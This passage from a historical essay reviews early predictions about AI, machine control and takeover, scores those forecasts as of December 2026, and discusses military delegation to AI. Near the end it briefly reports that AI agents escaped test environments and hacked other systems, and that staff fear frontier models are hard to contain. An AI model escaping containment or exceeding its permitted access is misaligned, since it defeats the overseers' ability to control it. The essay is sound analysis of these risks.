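Governments have since made some explicit promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep human control and involvement for every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States had agreed on little else about military AI.

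These are political commitments without inspections, and they differ in scope. The Biden-Xi agreement covers the final decision, but it would not prevent a government from using AI to interpret satellite data or recommend a response. In 1979 and 1980, the errors arose in the warning rather than the decision. The 2022 declaration also covers the information leaders receive, though "involvement" could mean anything from an independent check to a glance at a screen.

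In conventional war, armed forces have delegated much more to machines. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. In February 2024 a US military official said that image-recognition programs had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking the results. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target through the last part of an attack after jamming has cut their link to the operator who chose it.

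The most disputed case is Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that a system called Lavender had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person still formally made the decision but had far less time to check the machine's output than NORAD officers had in 1979.

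## How historians and forecasters have judged the predictions

Most histories of early AI focus on why researchers promised machines that would outclass people and delivered so little. Historians differ over whether those promises came from courage, youthful enthusiasm or salesmanship. They pay far less attention to what the same researchers said about people delegating decisions to machines or machines taking over. More recently, AI forecasters have cited the old predictions as evidence either that warnings about machine control have a long history or that AI researchers always exaggerate.

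### Pioneers and their critics

People close to the field wrote the first histories of AI. McCorduck published hers in 1979 and later wrote *The Fifth Generation* with Feigenbaum, one of the researchers in her history. Crevier published his in 1993. Powell counts both writers among the insiders who celebrated AI's "hero pioneers". Histories of that kind make bold forecasts look like signs of vision and critics such as Weizenbaum look like intruders.

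McCorduck tended to side with the researchers. She wrote that the AI community felt it was the victim of "outright lies" in the *Life* article. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories to judge the field's old forecasts, got the impression from hers that Dreyfus had argued badly and that AI researchers had rightly ignored him. Crevier's book gave him nearly the opposite impression. Muehlhauser then read Dreyfus's 1965 report and decided that its criticisms of the AI methods of the time were largely correct.

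But Powell's description doesn't quite fit either book. Crevier wrote that older researchers realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality". Moravec, an insider, admitted to him that many researchers had got caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration", because they had promised ARPA too much in one proposal and felt they could not promise less in the next. McCorduck recorded Fredkin's fear of machines with their own goals and Minsky's remark about a possible "huge disaster". Without her interviews there would be much less evidence that anyone in the field worried about control.

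Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) is more openly celebratory. She describes the advances of those two decades as a "satisfying vindication" of McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. She attributes much of the hostility to AI in the 1970s to a "pernicious anti-technological philosophy" in popular culture, and finds it ironic that Minsky advised the makers of *2001*, in which a computer commits murder. His involvement is less ironic if *Life* reported his warnings roughly correctly, since he thought that people might really lose control of a machine.

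### A dispute about human nature

Grabiner (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence: Debates about Its Use and Abuse*, compared the quarrels over AI with those over Darwin's theory of evolution in the nineteenth century. Two years later, Grabiner argued that the real controversy was about people and hardly about computers. The question was whether a person is just a kind of machine if a machine can do what a person does.

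She also showed this with two philosophical disputes besides the ones over Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. In 1961 J. R. Lucas cited Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system contains a statement it cannot prove. Lucas said that a person standing outside the system can see that the statement is true, so the mind must be more than a machine. His critics replied that people can't always see it either. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so thorough that his written answers seem fluent. The man still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that a computer giving the same answers need not understand anything.

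Both arguments could be correct without making anyone safer. A machine that understands nothing in Searle's sense could still run a country's defences badly. Grabiner's reading explains why McCarthy and Weizenbaum became so angry about psychotherapy, but it explains little about Good or Fredkin, who cared much more about what machines would do than about what they would imply for human dignity.

Her explanation of the forecasts is more useful. She thought that researchers in a young science often stretch a few early successes into a worldview, as some Darwinists did when they used evolution to defend white supremacy or ruthless business. She added that this enthusiasm might even have been psychologically necessary for the field's successes. She expected AI researchers to become more modest as the field matured, and in 1986 she had some evidence, since the builders of expert systems, programs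 that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow subject, mostly made limited claims. Her forecast has done poorly, because the field became more ambitious as it matured.

Grabiner also examined in detail a claim about BACON, a set of programs that Simon and two colleagues wrote in the early 1980s to find scientific laws in tables of data. One program rediscovered Joseph Black's eighteenth-century law for the final temperature of two mixed liquids, and introduced a quantity equivalent to the one now called specific heat. Grabiner showed that, contrary to its makers' claim, the program had not started from the same point as the scientists, because its makers had already chosen its variables. Black had to separate heat from temperature, which nobody had clearly done before him, and to decide which experiments mattered. He set aside, for example, the fact that a blacksmith can heat an iron rod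 by beating it. Grabiner wrote that the work of discovery is nearly over once someone has picked the right data.

### Hype, myth and money

Other scholars have asked what the predictions did for the people who made them. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, collected about 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and 600 from *New Scientist*, covering 1950 to 1975, and read about a hundred from each magazine closely. They wanted to test the view that journalists exaggerated what computers could do while scientists tried to correct them. They found researchers building the "AI myth" in their own articles, often in the same ways as the journalists:

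- They borrowed words from human life. A 1971 headline announced that a Japanese robot had "real feeling", though the robot had only a sense of touch.
- They moved present shortcomings into a future in which someone would have solved them. In a 1972 article on chess, Michie admitted that no single technique would bring a "magic transformation" but added that better ways to represent chess knowledge could have great consequences.
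- They argued with sceptics, and the arguments kept the subject in public view.

Natale and Ballatore use "myth" to mean a story that organises people's hopes, whether or not it is true. They deliberately explain true and false beliefs in the same way. This approach is sensible for studying how an idea spreads, but it leaves open whether a given forecast was reasonable. They also compare AI with parapsychology, another field whose disputes never seem to end. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because anybody can test a chess program by playing against it.

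*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018) centers on money and treats Simon and Newell's forecasts as promises, statements that commit the speaker to a course of action. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in 1958 that the forecasts were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they wanted leading thinkers to concern themselves with developments only a decade away. Their reply is good evidence that they meant the dates seriously, since they defended the dates in print when they could have called them after-dinner talk.

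Such forecasts encouraged the fear that machines would take people's jobs, and the US government did respond to that fear. Garvey recounts that President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. A federal bibliography listed more than 800 publications on automation from 1956 to 1963, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. Ordinary factory automation probably had more to do with the alarm than theorem-proving programs did. Even so, officials could take a prediction about computers seriously when it involved a threat to something they already cared about.

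Garvey goes further and says that the promises of Simon and Newell induced ARPA to fund them and other pioneers. The evidence for this is weaker. ARPA set up its computing office in 1962, more than four years after the speech. The historian Thomas Haigh, in his *Communications of the ACM* column on the supposed first AI winter, writes that most of ARPA's early AI money went to MIT and Stanford, and that Simon and Newell's university did not at first receive funding on that scale. The agency gave the money to people it knew, without formal competition or specific deliverables, so their laboratories did not need publicity in *Life* to get funded.

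Garvey's account of the 1980s is more convincing. By then AI researchers had lost credibility with ARPA, and Feigenbaum found that warning about a rival could attract funding as effectively as promising results. In 1981 he praised Japan's computer project in a speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. The United States, Britain and the European Community soon had large programmes of their own. Minsky's remark in his interview that the Russians were three years behind is also the kind of warning that raises money, but his warning about losing control of the machines is not.

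Haigh agrees that AI was "born in hype", but he sees its founders more as "brilliant boondogglers", who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions, than as servants of the Pentagon. His *AI History Project* describes AI as a brand, attached since the 1950s to one unrelated technology after another, with a revolution that "always lay a decade away". That timescale fits the field's most quotable people better than the field as a whole. Simon often talked like that, but in 1970 Good expected to wait 24 years, and the median respondent in the Michie poll expected to wait 50.

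### McCarthy's attendance at Lake Como

In these accounts, the pioneers are confident, the critics are outsiders, and Weizenbaum is the only researcher who dissents. Powell thinks this contrast persisted even in newer work that is much less favorable to the pioneers, because that work again concentrated on Weizenbaum.

Accounts differ on whether McCarthy attended the Lake Como meeting. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of cognitive science, wrote in 2016 that some researchers had met there but that McCarthy "refused to join them" because he thought it too soon to speculate. That would mean the best-known man on the guest list was unwilling to discuss the dangers. But Powell found him in the Rockefeller Foundation's file as one of the expert speakers. The file can be trusted on this point because Powell could tell from the archives which of Michie's invitees had been unable to come.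 Boden's mistake may stem from a letter of April 1972 in which McCarthy told Michie that the meeting might waste everybody's time. Someone who knew about the letter but not that McCarthy had attended could easily have mistaken his doubt for a refusal.

The correction undercuts the verdict that McCarthy was indifferent. He thought about the risks and travelled to Italy to discuss them, though he still preferred to leave policy for later. Michie fits the old contrast even less well. In 1976 he accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" in a review, but that same year he tried for the third time to bring researchers, a historian and a politician together to discuss the dangers of AI.

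Powell therefore has good grounds for saying that leading figures raised the risks and then put off acting. She is less persuasive when she likens them to present-day researchers who worry about very advanced machines and neglect nearer harms, since the group's list included political tyrants with large databases. The participants predicted fairly well what people would want to do with the machines, though they were wrong about how the machines would work. Powell also points out that some of the harms on the list arrived through neural networks, a method the group had not considered. Courts, for instance, use programs to predict who will reoffend, and companies and countries compete fiercely over AI.

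### The predictions in arguments about AI risk

Writers who worry about advanced AI have searched the same period for predecessors. The timeline that lukeprog published in 2012 lists ideas up to 1993 about AI as a possible catastrophe, and leaves out predictions that only said AI would arrive. It features Good's 1970 paper prominently, for its call for an association and its argument that the machine could choose its own operators. It also includes Good's 1982 suggestion that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical.

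lukeprog's timeline omits the *Life* interview, Michie's computerised cities and McCarthy's letter. McCarthy's example of a machine that controls its designer to get its reward would easily have qualified for inclusion, but the letter was private and lukeprog may not have known of it. A reader of the timeline could conclude that Good was almost alone in making such predictions around 1970.

When a reader asked whether the exercise had been worth the time, lukeprog said it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea that later writers had overlooked, and hadn't found one. That is a fair reason for reading old texts, but a list of forerunners doesn't show whether they were right, since several people can independently reach the same mistaken conclusion.

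Others use the same decades to discredit current claims. Muehlhauser had met the argument that people have repeatedly exaggerated AI's prospects, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Critics often cite the three-to-eight-year timetable that *Life* attributed to Minsky, although he denied it. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* accuses today's promoters of following an original "hype playbook", in which researchers stressed the contest with the Soviets and argued that human beings were only complicated machines. Minsky did both in *Life*, though the article also used the Soviet Union to explain why nobody would dare to switch off a dangerous system.

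Muehlhauser found some truth in the charge of exaggeration. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but thought that later writers had overstated it. His main example is Simon's forecast that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. The context shows that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This is a weaker defence than it looks, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at every job, so long as the machines' lead is smallest there. Simon still predicted that machines would be able to do all of this work. He was also right about where machines would be least competitive, at least in the case of rough manual work.

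After about 1973 most researchers became cautious. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser studied, only three date from 1971 to 1992, and two of those are Moravec's. Researchers themselves coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior figures urged their colleagues not to promise too much. These two decades are an exception to the claim that the field has predicted human-level AI continuously since the 1950s.

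The inference has a deeper fault, because someone who predicts every ten years that human-level AI is ten years away will have the same record of failure whether it arrives in the next decade or never. A crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little those failures prove. If something has not happened in *n* equal periods, and nothing else is known about it, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next period at 1/(*n* + 2). Five decades without human-level AI, from 1970 to 2020, give a one in seven chance for the following decade, which is far from certain but too high to dismiss.

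Recent forecasts are a better test, because the forecasters had real systems to judge from. Levermore (2023) compared progress with a 2016 survey of experts and found that AI had improved faster than the experts had expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at game playing and robotics. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had himself expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

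Anyone who had discounted every forecast because of Simon and Minsky would have done badly in those 18 months. Some skepticism is still justified, because Todd found that company leaders, who have the most to gain from excitement, were slightly too optimistic, though no other group was. His results also come from short-term forecasts about scores and revenue. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that forecasts for ten years or more are often too vague to be judged. Predictions of machine control usually have the same defect.

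### The predictions in December 2026

Of the predictions from Simon's speech to the late 1970s, the dated ones are the easiest to score.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | True many times over, decades late |
| Minsky, as *Life* quoted him: average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Wrong by decades |
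| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Wrong |
| Moravec: machines that think as well as people | Late 1980s | Wrong |
| Michie poll, median answer: adult human level | 2022 | Close, if the best models of 2026 qualify |
| McCarthy: AI in 5 to 500 years | 1982 to 2477 | Right or still open, but almost impossible to get wrong |

The anonymous respondents to the poll made more accurate predictions than the famous men. If human-level AI arrived in 2026, 54 years after 1972, the 42 per cent who chose more than fifty years were right, and those who chose fifty were only four years out. Some respondents no doubt picked a large round number without much thought, as several of their better-known colleagues did with a smaller one.

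**Chess.** Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue by four games to two in 1996 and lost the rematch a year later. Garvey counts Deep Blue's win as the belated fulfilment of Simon and Newell's prediction. The win mattered less than they had expected. Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled that early researchers believed anyone who understood the essence of chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue, though superb at chess, could do nothing else.

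In a talk announced by UW-Milwaukee, Haigh said that no technology sold as AI had come close to human-like intelligence, but that verdict is out of date. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for it, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

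Machines' abilities are uneven. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported that in October 2026, 14 per cent of the answers seven chatbots gave about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Of the accomplishments listed in *Life*, reading Shakespeare and telling a joke now seem much easier for a machine than greasing a car.

The success also came by a route that most of the founders had rejected. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how neural networks revived largely outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, after Minsky and Papert had helped to discredit an early version in 1969. Skinner's "vindication" therefore applies to the founders' goal but mostly not to their method. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer to the method that worked. He suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages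 might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job and groups of them work together, and that such a machine might be very hard to invent.

Machines now do original mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and that it solved or made progress on 372. The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that the specialist Dana Moshkovitz called the construction used in the proof completely new. Grabiner's objection to BACON therefore no longer fully applies, because people still chose the problems but nobody gave the model the idea that solved them.

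Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion is harder to judge. AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so machines are helping to design better machines, as he said they would, though alongside thousands of people and at enormous expense. His argument also assumed that nothing else would slow the process down, but the time needed for experiments may limit progress even if machines think faster. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists about their work with AI. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk.

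People have given computers a great deal of control, though not in the way Darrach's *Life* article predicted. Planners have not given them nearly complete control of any national economy, and armed forces have delegated most in targeting and warning. Private users have delegated more quickly. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents can send email and make purchases through any accounts a customer connects. Customers delegate these tasks for convenience, the motive Darrach described, but most could stop at any time.

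No machine has taken over, but the fear that one might is no longer confined to a few eccentrics. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at the two companies doubt that anyone can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Both companies had also disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account (December 2026) of a Bloomberg report.

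These reports count against McCarthy's expectation that people would understand AI by the time they could build it. They partly support Minsky's worry that human minds might be unable to manage such machines, but they don't yet support his claim that people might never regain control, since the companies can still decide not to release a model.

Michie's respondents in 1972 could choose among only three words to describe the risk of a takeover, with no date by which it might happen. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reports in *AISN #81* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, while judging current models low-risk. His estimate is much more precise than "substantial", but ten years without extinction would not prove it wrong.
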